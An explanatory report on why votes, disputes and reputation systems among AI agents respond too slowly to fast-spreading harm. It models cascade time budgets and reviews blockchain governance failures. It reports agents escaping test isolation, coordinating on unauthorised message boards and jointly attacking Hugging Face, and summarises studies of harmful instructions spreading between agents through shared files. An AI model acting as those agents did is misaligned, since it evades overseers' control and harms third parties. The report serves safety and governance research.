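# Collective decisions and fast-spreading harm among AI agents: the speed mismatch

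## What the problem is and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions for a person or organisation with little step-by-step supervision. It plans a step, carries it out with the tools it has (a browser, a payment account, a code editor), reads the result and plans again. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and their owners may know nothing about each other. When an agent does harm, the owners or the agents themselves can decide together how to respond, for example by voting, going to arbitration or lowering the agent's rating in a reputation system. These processes take time, and harm that spreads from agent to agent can be complete before any of them produces a result.

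### Agents with different owners

Online marketplaces are one case. Large retailers already run pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Software projects are another case, in which many people send coding agents to work on one codebase, the shared source code behind a program. Coding agents write much of the code for OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, under one licence and with review by the project's maintainers. Trading venues also run on automated bidders. Tesla's Autobidder bids into the electricity market for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, and advertising exchanges clear auctions in milliseconds.

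Private individuals may also take part through their AI assistants. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. They negotiate through a third agent, and one gives way in return for a payment that it can spend on its owner's next request.

Planned cooperation among many agents is still uncommon. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly kept their agents in-house or limited them to narrow customer-facing jobs. Unplanned contact happens more easily, because a customer can send an agent to a help desk that a firm built for people.

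An owner can switch off its own agent but can do little beyond that. Laws and Lazou (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that where different parties run the agents, nobody sees the whole task or has the authority to enforce correct behaviour on everyone. Each organisation's logs stay within that organisation. Once it has sent another organisation a payment or a customer record, it cannot take it back without the recipient's help. Restraint may even hurt the owner that practises it, since Reid and colleagues note that an organisation whose agents limit their use of a shared resource soon loses out to those whose agents do not.

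A marketplace operator has more power than a member, since it can suspend any agent on its own platform. But the same harm may also be spreading through a public directory of software tools, an identity provider and two other marketplaces, and Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to an outcome that responsibility is hard to trace and central oversight may not be possible.

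### Votes, disputes and reputations

A *collective procedure* is a way for a population to decide together. The simplest is a vote, in which members choose under a counting rule they accepted beforehand and the result binds everyone, including the losers. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a very simple version in one experiment. Every round, each agent must vote to remove one other agent, and any agent that gets enough of the votes is removed.

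Dispute resolution starts with a complaint that a particular agent or action broke the rules. Arbitrators look at the evidence and give a ruling. Many systems also set a *challenge window*, a period in which others can dispute a claim or action before it becomes final.

A reputation system records how an agent behaved in earlier dealings and shows the record to anyone who might deal with that agent next. Others can then stop dealing with a harmful agent without anyone having to order its removal.

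*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines all of these in a design for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent's score is roughly the share of its recorded outcomes that were good, and agents with higher scores carry more weight in votes. Disputes go to a new panel that excludes the original reviewers. Johnson simulated the voting with 100 agents but did not test the sanctions or the limits on disputes, which are the parts of the design that would restrain a harmful agent.

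Removal can be partial or temporary. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a scale that runs from keeping an agent away from valuable transactions, through a temporary ban, to permanent exclusion. A population can apply any of these measures to one agent or to a whole group.

### How harm becomes a cascade

A *cascade* is harm that spreads because one agent's action causes or prompts similar action by others. Governments and researchers have begun to treat cascades as a risk separate from the failure of a single agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists cascades across agent populations, coordination failures and feedback loops among the things that can go wrong even when no individual agent is at fault. A cascade can spread by three routes.

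Agents can adopt a harmful plan from one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes starting such a plan from adopting one, and its experiment suggests that agents are much more likely to adopt one. In 20 scenarios where an agent could carry out a prohibited action, the four model set-ups tested did so in 0 to 5 per cent of cases on the normal version of the tasks. When the researchers inserted a record of harmful work already in progress and told the agent to continue, the rate rose to between 40 and 95 per cent, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked outright for the same harm. Because the records were synthetic and planted by the researchers, the result suggests that an exposed agent often goes along with a harmful plan, but does not show such plans arising and spreading unaided.

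Agents also need a channel for sharing a plan. Wu and colleagues found an easily overlooked one in a common coding agent, where two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a default network connection.

Their interest came from a real incident. Investigators from METR and Redwood, two AI safety research groups, counted roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board that OpenAI agents used, and about 700 agents that took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. It is still unclear how the agents came to gather there. They may have passed the board's location along a hidden channel, started from the same inputs, or found it independently.

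Agents can act together without exchanging messages if many of them react the same way to a common signal. Suppose an electricity seller lowers its price a little, and thousands of shopping agents, each acting for its own household, read the new price and switch on the same afternoon. This is more likely when many agents run on the same few language models. In tests of more than 350 models, cited by Reid and colleagues, two models that both got an answer wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Blocking messages between the shopping agents would not prevent the mass switch, because they respond only to the price.

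If the seller then raises its price to cope with the rush, the shopping agents leave together for the next-cheapest supplier, which raises its price in turn. This is feedback, in which agents affect each other through a shared price or resource and each round of action sets off the next. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market as the best-known case. In GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as a fishery or pasture, models with neutral instructions usually used it up quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. Agents that see others taking too much may start taking more themselves.

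The routes matter for collective procedures because votes to expel, disputes and reputation scores all target particular agents. A harmful plan that passes from agent to agent has an originator, at least in principle, but harm from a common signal or a feedback loop may have none. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) makes the general point that agents can each follow their own objective and still produce a harmful result together, which testing them individually may miss. In the electricity example, every shopping agent has a clean record and has done what its owner wanted. The population would have to vote on whether to pause an activity, such as switching, and the need for that vote is harder to see from any one agent's behaviour.

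### Response time and time budget

In a hypothetical case, a few hundred restaurants buy vegetables through one online marketplace. Each has its own AI purchasing agent, and the agents share a list of suppliers' bank details. One agent reads a forged notice from a wholesaler and changes the wholesaler's entry. Other agents consult the list, pay the new account and copy the change into their own records. A chef rings the wholesaler about a missing delivery, learns of the fraud and switches off her agent, but this doesn't stop the others. Members can freeze payments to a supplier by majority vote, so she calls one. They read her evidence and agree almost unanimously, but the account is empty by the time the operator blocks it.

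Nobody in this story voted wrongly. The trouble lies in the *response time*, which runs from the first harmful act until a countermeasure takes effect. It has three parts:

- *Detection* lasts from the false entry until somebody recognises the fraud.
- *Decision* lasts from then until the members have a result.
- *Enforcement* lasts from the result until the payment software refuses the account.

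Detection time is easy to leave out, because people tend to start counting when they learn of a problem. It can be long in a population with many owners, since each organisation may see only a small oddity on its own side, and some are not looking. A survey cited in *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) found that organisations actively monitor only 47.1 per cent of the agents they deploy.

Enforcement can also be slow. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that checks its spending limit only at the start of a days-long negotiation and closes the deal after its owner has lowered the limit. An expelled agent may also come back under a new identity. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so telling one that it is under sanction achieves little. Johnson therefore has the system itself block a sanctioned agent's access.

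A simulation of wildfire monitoring shows why it is useful to measure the parts of a delay separately. In *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (2026), drones detect possible fires, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) records agreement on each alert, and a person validates it. Under normal load, the blockchain step accounted for about 12 per cent of the total delay and human review for about 28 per cent. Sensing and coordination therefore made up the other 60 per cent, and most of the delay would have remained even if the decision had been instant. Elsewhere, the paper puts all governance-related delay at no more than 8 per cent of detection time, which seems hard to reconcile with those shares. The shares are therefore more useful as an example of the method than as a finding.

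Whether a given response time is too long depends on the *time budget*: the longest response time that still keeps the harm below a stated limit. Somebody has to state the limit, and it will differ from case to case. The restaurants might tolerate a few lost payments, while a hospital might not tolerate the leak of one patient's file. With a limit in place, the problem comes down to one comparison. The collective procedure fails when

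detection time + decision time + enforcement time > time budget.

Failure here means only that the procedure did not keep the harm below the limit. A late ruling can still compensate victims or keep the culprit out of the next transaction. Wu and colleagues draw on epidemiology to argue similarly that collective failure can follow when a harmful strategy spreads faster than correction and containment. *Governing at Machine Speed* describes a process in which a person must notice, evaluate, escalate and act, and compares it with intruders who moved between machines in 27 seconds, according to one security firm. A human committee would plainly be too slow to respond in that time. But the figure comes from computer break-ins and does not show how often a population of agents will have so little time to respond.

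Designers can slow the spread of harm or speed up the response. To respond faster, a population can speed up its votes or agree on a *precommitted response*, a countermeasure approved in advance for use when a stated condition occurs. The measurable condition that sets it off is the *trigger*. An *automatic stop*, which financial markets call a circuit breaker, is a precommitted response in which software pauses, limits or isolates agents without a fresh decision. The population can also set up an *emergency body*, a small group with authority to act at once for everybody, within limits and subject to later review. *Ratification* is the later collective decision that confirms, changes or reverses what the group did.

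Johnson's design has something close to this for content that is plainly illegal or poses immediate harm. A designated reviewer quickly assesses the report, the system hides the material if the report looks credible, and the full review follows.

Designers can lengthen the budget by slowing the harm. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. In the restaurants' case, a rule that no agent may pay a newly changed account until the next day would have left time for the chef's phone call to make a difference, without changing the voting rules.

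### What a faster response may cost

Some of the time a collective procedure takes is wasted, such as time spent waiting for a member to open a message. The rest goes into things that make the result worth having, and a faster response may lose them.

*Legitimacy* is a decision's standing with those it binds. It depends on who authorised the decision, by what procedure, and whether anyone can contest it. Members need notice of a vote and a chance to argue, and the wholesaler needs a chance to object before the marketplace cuts off its income. An operator who skips these steps may lack the right to act, even with good reasons. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across shared infrastructure. Members can provide some of the authority an operator needs by approving the action in advance, if they understand what they are approving.

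The other is *accuracy*, which is how often a decision stops real harm and spares harmless agents. Software that froze every supplier account with new bank details and a run of payments would have saved the restaurants' money. It would also freeze the account of an honest wholesaler that had changed banks. That is a *false alarm*, a trigger that fires when no cascade is under way, and it does more harm the more agents it stops. Harsh sanctions can do damage even where they are never imposed. Idowu and colleagues warn that they may make agents too cautious to cooperate in legitimate ways. Slow decisions can be inaccurate too, because agents that share a model can deliberate at length and still make the same mistake.

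Leaving a person in charge of an automatic response gives only limited protection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an automated US missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. When a response can be reversed, some of the harm can be repaired afterwards. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes procedures for restarting agents safely if a review finds that the interruption was unwarranted. The honest wholesaler would then get its account back, but might not recover the week's orders.

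## How fast harm spreads among agents

How quickly a population must respond depends on how quickly the harm grows. Epidemiologists have long modelled this kind of growth, and even their simplest model can be used to calculate how much time the population has to respond.

### The growth rate and the time budget

The model follows the number of affected agents, meaning agents that have taken up the harmful behaviour and can pass it on. The *adoption rate*, b, is how many more agents each affected agent wins over per minute while nearly all the others are still unaffected. The *recovery rate*, g, is the share of affected agents that stop each minute, either because they correct themselves or because somebody resets or disconnects them. The growth rate is the difference, r = b − g. Starting from I₀ affected agents, the number after t minutes is at first about

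I(t) = I₀ × e^(rt).

Now let L be the largest number of affected agents that the population can tolerate. The time budget, D*, is the time the curve takes to reach L:

D* = ln(L / I₀) / r.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, the harm starts with one agent. Each affected agent spreads it to another every four minutes on average, so b = 0.25 per minute, and stays affected for 20 minutes on average, so g = 0.05 per minute. The growth rate is then 0.20 per minute, and the number of affected agents doubles about every 3.5 minutes. If the population can tolerate 100 affected agents, D* = ln(100) / 0.20, or about 23 minutes. Detection, decision and enforcement must all fit into that time.

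Because the budget depends on the logarithm of L, raising the limit adds little time. Tolerating 200 affected agents instead of 100 adds one doubling, or 3.5 minutes. Starting with ten affected agents instead of one halves the budget to 11.5 minutes. The growth rate matters much more. Halving b alone would extend the budget to about an hour, which is the argument for designs that slow agents down.

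Discussions of epidemics often centre on the reproduction number, which is how many others each affected agent wins over before it recovers. Here it is b / g = 5. An outbreak can grow if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. At 0.8, for example, one seed leads on average to five affected agents in total, including itself. But the reproduction number doesn't measure how fast an outbreak grows, so a population needs r to tell whether it has time for a vote. If the same two rates applied per day instead of per minute, the reproduction number would still be 5, but the time budget would be 23 days.

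A cascade can also die out by chance while few agents are affected. In the simplest random version of the model, this happens one time in five at these rates. But a large population gives cascades many opportunities to start. If 1,000 agents each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong on a given day, there will be at least one seed on 63 per cent of days, according to a formula that Wu and colleagues use.

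### When growth is not exponential

Exponential growth cannot last, because affected agents increasingly meet others that are already affected. With this correction, the number of affected agents among the 1,000 follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at 800, where recoveries balance new adoptions. The time budget hardly changes, since the number reaches 100 after 23.7 minutes instead of 23.0. It passes 400 less than ten minutes later, so if a countermeasure arrives ten minutes late, about four times the tolerable number of agents are already affected.

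The model fails when agents react to a common signal, because no agent has to influence another. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three language models as traders, and all three sold their whole position after reading one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided in the same way, the headline caused a crash in every run, because all the sell orders arrived within a single decision cycle. In the model's terms, I₀ is already above L when the harm begins, so there is no time budget. False news could move markets fast long before such agents existed, as in 2000, when a fake press release cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

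Growth can also be slower than exponential if agents rarely come into contact, as seems to have happened in the most detailed experiment on contagion between agents.

### Adoption and contact in experiments

The adoption rate is how often an affected agent's work reaches an unaffected agent, multiplied by how likely the recipient is to carry on with it. The 20-scenario benchmark by Wu and colleagues measures only the second quantity. Its recipients carried on with unsafe work 40 to 95 per cent of the time. If that range holds here, an affected agent would have to reach a new recipient every 1.6 to 3.8 minutes to produce the example's b of 0.25. This seems possible for agents that share a busy workspace, but the benchmark has no data on how often agents reach each other, so it can't confirm this.

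The samples were also small. Each model attempted each scenario once per condition, and the researchers calculate that even zero harmful results in 20 normal tasks would be compatible with a true rate of almost 14 per cent. The benchmark does not provide a recovery rate either. In a follow-up test, agents received only part of the unsafe record, and one model did no harm in 60 attempts but never finished the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 attempts and the other 38 ended unresolved, so the absence of harm does not necessarily mean that it recovered.

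*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked how harmful instructions spread through simulated populations. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message one another and could only read and write the files that their owners exchanged. The researchers planted harmful instructions in three files in a population of 30 assistants and ran the simulation for up to 60 time steps. They repeated this for three populations with each of four language models, for a total of 12 runs.

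The instructions reached most of the assistants in every run: 60 to 80 per cent with the most resistant model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90 to 100 per cent with the two least resistant. But growth was roughly linear, at about one new assistant every two time steps. The main limit was how often unaffected assistants came across the instructions. In a related set of smaller simulations, an assistant that read an affected file adopted the instructions 69 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 per cent of the files that unaffected assistants read contained them. The assistants also had to wait for their owners to give them tasks. There were about 190 tasks over 60 time steps, so each of the 30 assistants received one roughly every ten steps.

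If harm spreads linearly, the time budget is (L − I₀) / c, where c is the number of newly affected agents per time step. Starting from three affected assistants and adding half an assistant per step, harm reaches a limit of 15 in 24 steps and a limit of 30 in 54. Doubling the limit therefore roughly doubles the budget, whereas under exponential growth it adds only one doubling time.

It would be risky to assume that the spread would stay linear in a larger population. With three of the thirty assistants affected at the start, the number affected could double little more than three times, too few doublings to tell a straight line from the middle of an S-curve. Early in the runs, each affected assistant spread the planted instructions to between 1.3 and 2.1 others, which would normally mean accelerating growth while plenty of unaffected assistants remained. Each combination of model and population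 was also run only once. The researchers had tuned the instructions to spread, so the figures describe a deliberate attack and probably overstate how fast an accidental fault would spread.

The spread was much less even than the averages suggest. Of the affected assistants, 53 per cent passed the instructions to nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. In one run, a single widely read file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and, counting those they went on to affect, accounted for 22 of the 30 cases. In another, one chain of transmission stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because the affected files were still in circulation. A population watching that chain could easily have concluded that the spread was over and voted to end its response.

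### How much clean-up helps

The growth rate also depends on how quickly agents recover, and they may not recover much on their own. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied harmful instructions that pass between agents running on OpenClaw. In 90 trials, no affected agent got rid of the instructions by itself, even after five restarts, so recovery depended on someone outside removing them.

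The researchers then projected what this would mean for 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. They assumed that each agent interacts with five others per cycle and adopts the instructions as often as agents did in the tests, 40 to 84 per cent of the time depending on the language model. With the most susceptible model, the number of affected agents nears its maximum in seven or eight cycles. If owners clean up 5 per cent of the affected agents per cycle, the affected share settles at 95 to 97 per cent. If they clean up 50 per cent, it settles at 37 to 58 per cent.

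Clean-up may still gain enough time for other countermeasures to arrive, even though those ceilings make it look almost futile. Suppose the limit is 400 agents, or 1 per cent, and the cascade starts from one agent. By the same equations, raising clean-up from 5 to 50 per cent of affected agents per cycle lengthens the time budget from 3.8 to 6.3 cycles for the most susceptible model, and from 5.7 to 14.8 cycles for the least susceptible. Clean-up gains the most time when agents are already hard to persuade. Cleaning up half the affected agents per cycle ends the outbreak if each agent has only one contact per cycle and adopts at the average rate in the tests.

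This is a projection. It assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet any other, which the uneven transmission among the 30 assistants suggests is wrong, and a cycle has no fixed length in minutes. In the tests behind the projection, when the researchers stopped agents from running the harmful commands, the agents still passed the instructions on in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent before. Anyone counting affected agents only by their harmful acts would have missed nearly all of that spread.

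### Computer worms

Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are a precedent whose speed has been measured. The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. For a limit of 1 per cent of that number, the formula gives a time budget of about 80 seconds, which is too short for people to hold a vote and probably too short for them to notice that they need one.

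An agent has to read, reason and act before it can pass anything on, so Slammer is more useful as an extreme case than as a forecast. The slower Code Red worm of 2001 may be a closer comparison. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm of that kind to find how quickly defenders would have to react to keep infections below 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after a day. Defenders had about two hours if they could filter out the worm's code everywhere at once. If they blocked infected machines by address instead, they had to block each one within about 20 minutes of its infection.

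The same gap exists for agents, because a vote to expel removes one agent while the others carry on. In the 1,000-agent example, a measure that stops the harmful behaviour everywhere must take effect within 23 minutes. A population that relies on expulsion must remove each affected agent within about four and a half minutes after it adopts the behaviour. If removal takes longer, the average affected agent will spread the behaviour to more than one other before it is expelled, and the cascade will keep growing.

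### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far slower than Slammer, but the agents still finished it six days before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. It later published a timeline of the events in a technical report. The agent counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the METR and Redwood investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026).

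| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests after rebuilding a shared software store | Tens of thousands launched |
| 8 July, 16:01 | First logged message on a new unauthorised board | |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | One agent starts what becomes the main board | 53 posting after three hours, 76 after six |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share working Hugging Face credentials | |
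| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from a Hugging Face server | About 20% of those on the board join the attack at first |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own command on a Hugging Face server | Share in the attack climbs above 90% during the day |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, probably because of an outside process | |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | About 1,200 on the board and 700 in the attack, in total |
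| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | |

The main board's growth looks exponential for only a few hours, if at all. It went from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour. Over the next three hours the number of agents rose by less than half, a doubling time of nearly six hours. A growth rate estimated on the first evening would have been badly wrong by the next morning. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new sets of them on 10 and 11 July.

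Once one agent had found a way to extract data and another had reproduced it and posted the result, hundreds more quickly abandoned their tasks to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined. They reconstructed the times and relied heavily on AI to sort a very large volume of material, so the counts are approximate. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several server clusters in under 13 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed.

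Hugging Face responded within days, though accounts of when it noticed the attack differ slightly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection around Saturday 11 July. Either way, activity on the board had fallen sharply before the lockout, because many agents had stopped the previous day.

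OpenAI took much longer. Its alert came almost 11 days after the first logged message on the new board, and seven days and 20 hours after the first command on a Hugging Face server. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the company connected it to Hugging Face only the next day. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. Detection took up 97 per cent of the total response time, which was just over eight days from the first command on the Hugging Face server.

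There had been earlier signs. On 26 May, agents used a previous board to help them reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw an agent using the board. On 27 June, responders looking into another alert found that agents in a test were using the shared software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out the store, OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss of the old board as a side effect of that repair. The people leading the response did not understand the board's significance, and agents had a new one within a day or so of the tests resuming. The response was delayed partly because staff missed some of the agents' activity, and partly because what some staff had seen did not reach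 people who understood it and could act. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

A faster decision procedure would have made little difference here. If somebody with the authority to call a vote had recognised the main board on the evening of 8 July, members could have debated for a full day and still finished almost two days before the first command ran on a Hugging Face server. An instant vote on 19 July would have come six days after the attack ended. Even a cascade that takes days can therefore finish before anyone intervenes, if the people who could stop it take longer than that to notice it.

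OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. According to CyberScoop, it plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem stays unresolved. That would have been fast enough in July 2026, when the agents needed several hours to get from one foothold to several clusters. But in the 1,000-agent example, the time budget would have run out seven minutes before an alert sent at the 30-minute mark.

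## How long a vote takes and what a faster vote gives up

In July 2026 OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face. A population of agents that noticed a cascade at once would still have to decide what to do about it, and a binding vote can take weeks. The best-documented examples come from blockchain organisations. Their members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold, and software counts the votes and carries out the result, so nearly all of the delay is deliberate.

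### The steps of a binding vote

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions and settles them on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Compound is a lending service that runs on Ethereum. The Arbitrum Foundation's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* and Compound's documentation give these steps for changing each organisation's software:

| Step | Arbitrum | Compound | What it protects against |
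|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Backing of 1,000,000 votes | Backing of 25,000 votes | Nuisance proposals |
| Discussion | 7-day trial poll, then 3 days' notice | 2 days' notice | Votes on something members have not read |
| Voting | 14 to 16 days | 3 days | A result that depends on who happens to be online |
| Quorum | Half of all delegated votes, within fixed limits | 400,000 votes in favour | A small minority deciding for everyone |
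| Waiting period | About 18 days | 2 days | Members being bound before they can leave |
| Execution | By software, once anyone triggers it | By software, once anyone triggers it | An official who withholds the result |
| Shortest usual total | 42 days | 7 days | |

Arbitrum recommends, but does not require, a week of forum discussion followed by a trial poll. Proposals to spend from its treasury have a shorter waiting period and take at least 27 days. Cosmos, another blockchain network, is closer to Arbitrum than to Compound in how long a decision takes. According to Cosmos' *Governance Parameters*, proposers have up to 14 days to raise a deposit, and voting then lasts 14 days with a quorum of 40 per cent.

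Two rules protect against wealthy voters. Arbitrum and Compound record how many votes each member has just before voting opens, so nobody can buy tokens halfway through to swing the result. A large holder could also wait until the last hour and then supply both the quorum and the majority, leaving opponents no time to respond. If a proposal reaches its quorum in the last two days, Arbitrum keeps voting open for two days after that point. OpenZeppelin, which publishes software for such votes, offers a similar extension for the same reason.

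The waiting period after the result is mainly for the losing side. The Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* explains that members who disagree have eight days to withdraw their money. Passing the result to Ethereum takes about another week, and a final three days let unfinished transactions go through. So 18 of Arbitrum's 42 days come after the result, and would remain even if members decided instantly.

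Compound's seven-day process is more than 400 times as long as the 23-minute time budget in the 1,000-agent example. If someone had called a Compound-style vote at the first message on the new board on 8 July 2026, the result would have taken effect on 15 July, two days after Hugging Face locked out the last agents.

### The Compound error of 2021

On 29 September 2021 Compound put Proposal 62 into effect, changing how the service hands out its own token, COMP, as a reward to users. The new code contained an error that let some users claim far more than they were due. Several members had checked the proposal before it was approved by 729,781 votes to none. The full procedure had missed the error, and Compound had to go through it again before it could correct the code.

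Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said "There are no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution," as quoted in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Compound's documentation describes an emergency switch, but it covers only four functions, including borrowing, and not the distribution of COMP.

Within hours of the discovery, a member submitted Proposal 63 to suspend the rewards. It won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221 (Compound, 2021), but it would have broken other companies' services that claim rewards automatically. Tally, which publishes a newsletter on blockchain governance, reported that some members voted against it because they valued uninterrupted service more than the tokens still at risk. The proposer cancelled it on 6 October to avoid disrupting those services. Proposal 64, which fixed the error without breaking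 them, passed unopposed and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the fault appeared.

The losses grew in the meantime. Leshner had first put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million, because the faulty program held no more than that. Users had already claimed about 168,000. But anyone could top up the program from a larger reserve, and CoinDesk (2021) reported that people had added another $66 million in tokens by 3 October. By the middle of the month, users had returned 163,000 COMP but still held about 200,000 that they had wrongly claimed. Tally, using a slightly lower estimate, valued the missing tokens at about $60 million. Going by these figures, more than half of the wrongly claimed tokens left the program after the fault became public.

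Some of the delay was useful because it gave members time to weigh the harm that the first repair would do. The second repair arrived only a day or two later than the first could have. But Compound had no way to stop the payments while members argued about the repair. Tally suggested several remedies, including a fast-track vote with a much shorter delay and a higher threshold for approval.

### The Beanstalk attack of 2022

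Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, already had such a rule. Its members could pass a proposal after only one day if two-thirds of the voting power supported it.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's funds to their own account. At about 12:24 UTC the next day, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. Depositing the money in Beanstalk gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes. The proposal passed, the software paid out and the attacker repaid the loans, all in the same transaction.

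Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets. According to gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, written for the security company Immunefi, the headline figure of $181 million also includes Beanstalk's own tokens, which its team later destroyed. Fortune (2022) reported that Beanstalk's currency fell from about a dollar to 6.5 cents.

Speed was only part of the problem. The proposal had been public for a day, and the fatal flaw was that votes were counted at the moment of execution. Beanstalk's ordinary votes were not exposed to flash loans, because voting closed before anything took effect. Recording each member's votes even a few seconds earlier would have defeated this attack, since a flash loan cannot outlast its transaction. It would not have stopped somebody who borrowed the money for a week, but a longer delay helps there by giving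 other members time to notice and object. The two-thirds threshold did not help, because the attacker could borrow enough votes to meet it. Beanstalk later replaced this form of voting with a jointly controlled wallet.

Where every agent has one vote, an attacker can gain votes by starting extra agents instead of borrowing money. Giving wealth less weight doesn't prevent this. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that people decide whether an agent may keep running by contributing to one side or the other. Software adds the square roots of each side's contributions and squares the sum. Five supporters who contribute 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, which beats the 36 scored by one objector who contributes 36. But an objector posing as nine people who contribute 4 each would score (9 × 2)² = 324. The design therefore assumes that somebody has already verified that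 the voters are distinct people. A population that needs to vote quickly would have to do this before the emergency. Chandra and colleagues also say that their mechanism is unsuitable for catastrophic or irreversible harm.

### Voting at machine speed

Most of the days in these procedures give people time to hear of a proposal, read it and perhaps move their money. An agent can read a proposal and vote in seconds. But if the agents have no one they trust to count the votes, and some of them may lie or fail, they also have to agree on what the votes were.

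Suppose three agents are voting on whether to stop trading. A tells B that it votes to stop, and tells C that it votes to carry on. After one round of messages, B and C don't know that their tallies differ, so they need a second round to compare what they heard. Even then, B cannot tell whether A lied or C is misreporting A's vote. If there is a fourth agent and it is honest, B can go by the majority of the reports.

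Computer scientists have shown that if messages can arrive late, a group needs more than three times as many members as liars to be sure of agreeing. In the worst case, agreement takes at least one more round of messages than there are liars. When nothing goes wrong, common systems need about three rounds. One member sends out a proposal, the others confirm to each other that they received the same one, and then they confirm that enough others have confirmed. At a fifth of a second per message, this takes less than a second.

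Discussion takes much longer if agents speak in turn. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), juries of language models deliberated for an average of 44 to 72 turns, depending on the model and its instructions. At a hypothetical 20 seconds per turn, that is 15 to 24 minutes, which would use up most or all of the time budget in the 1,000-agent example. Some juries still reached no verdict. A deliberation ended when nobody had changed their vote for three rounds in a row, or 36 turns, so the hung juries were truly deadlocked, and faster models would only have reached that point sooner.

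*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is a much fuller design for agents with different owners. It splits power so that agents make the working rules, software carries them out on a public blockchain, and people judge misconduct. Every agent has a responsible human owner, who bears the penalties, and agents cannot change the founding rules.

A proposal for a new rule needs at least five sponsors. A committee receives data on past performance and takes a straw poll, then holds up to three rounds of discussion in random speaking order. Each agent has one vote, whatever its wealth or reputation, and ranks all the options. The winner is the option that does best in head-to-head comparisons, provided at least 60 per cent of agents take part. Software then checks the winning proposal against the founding rules. A designated agent fills in a code template to match the proposal, and a final check confirms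 that the code is what the agents approved.

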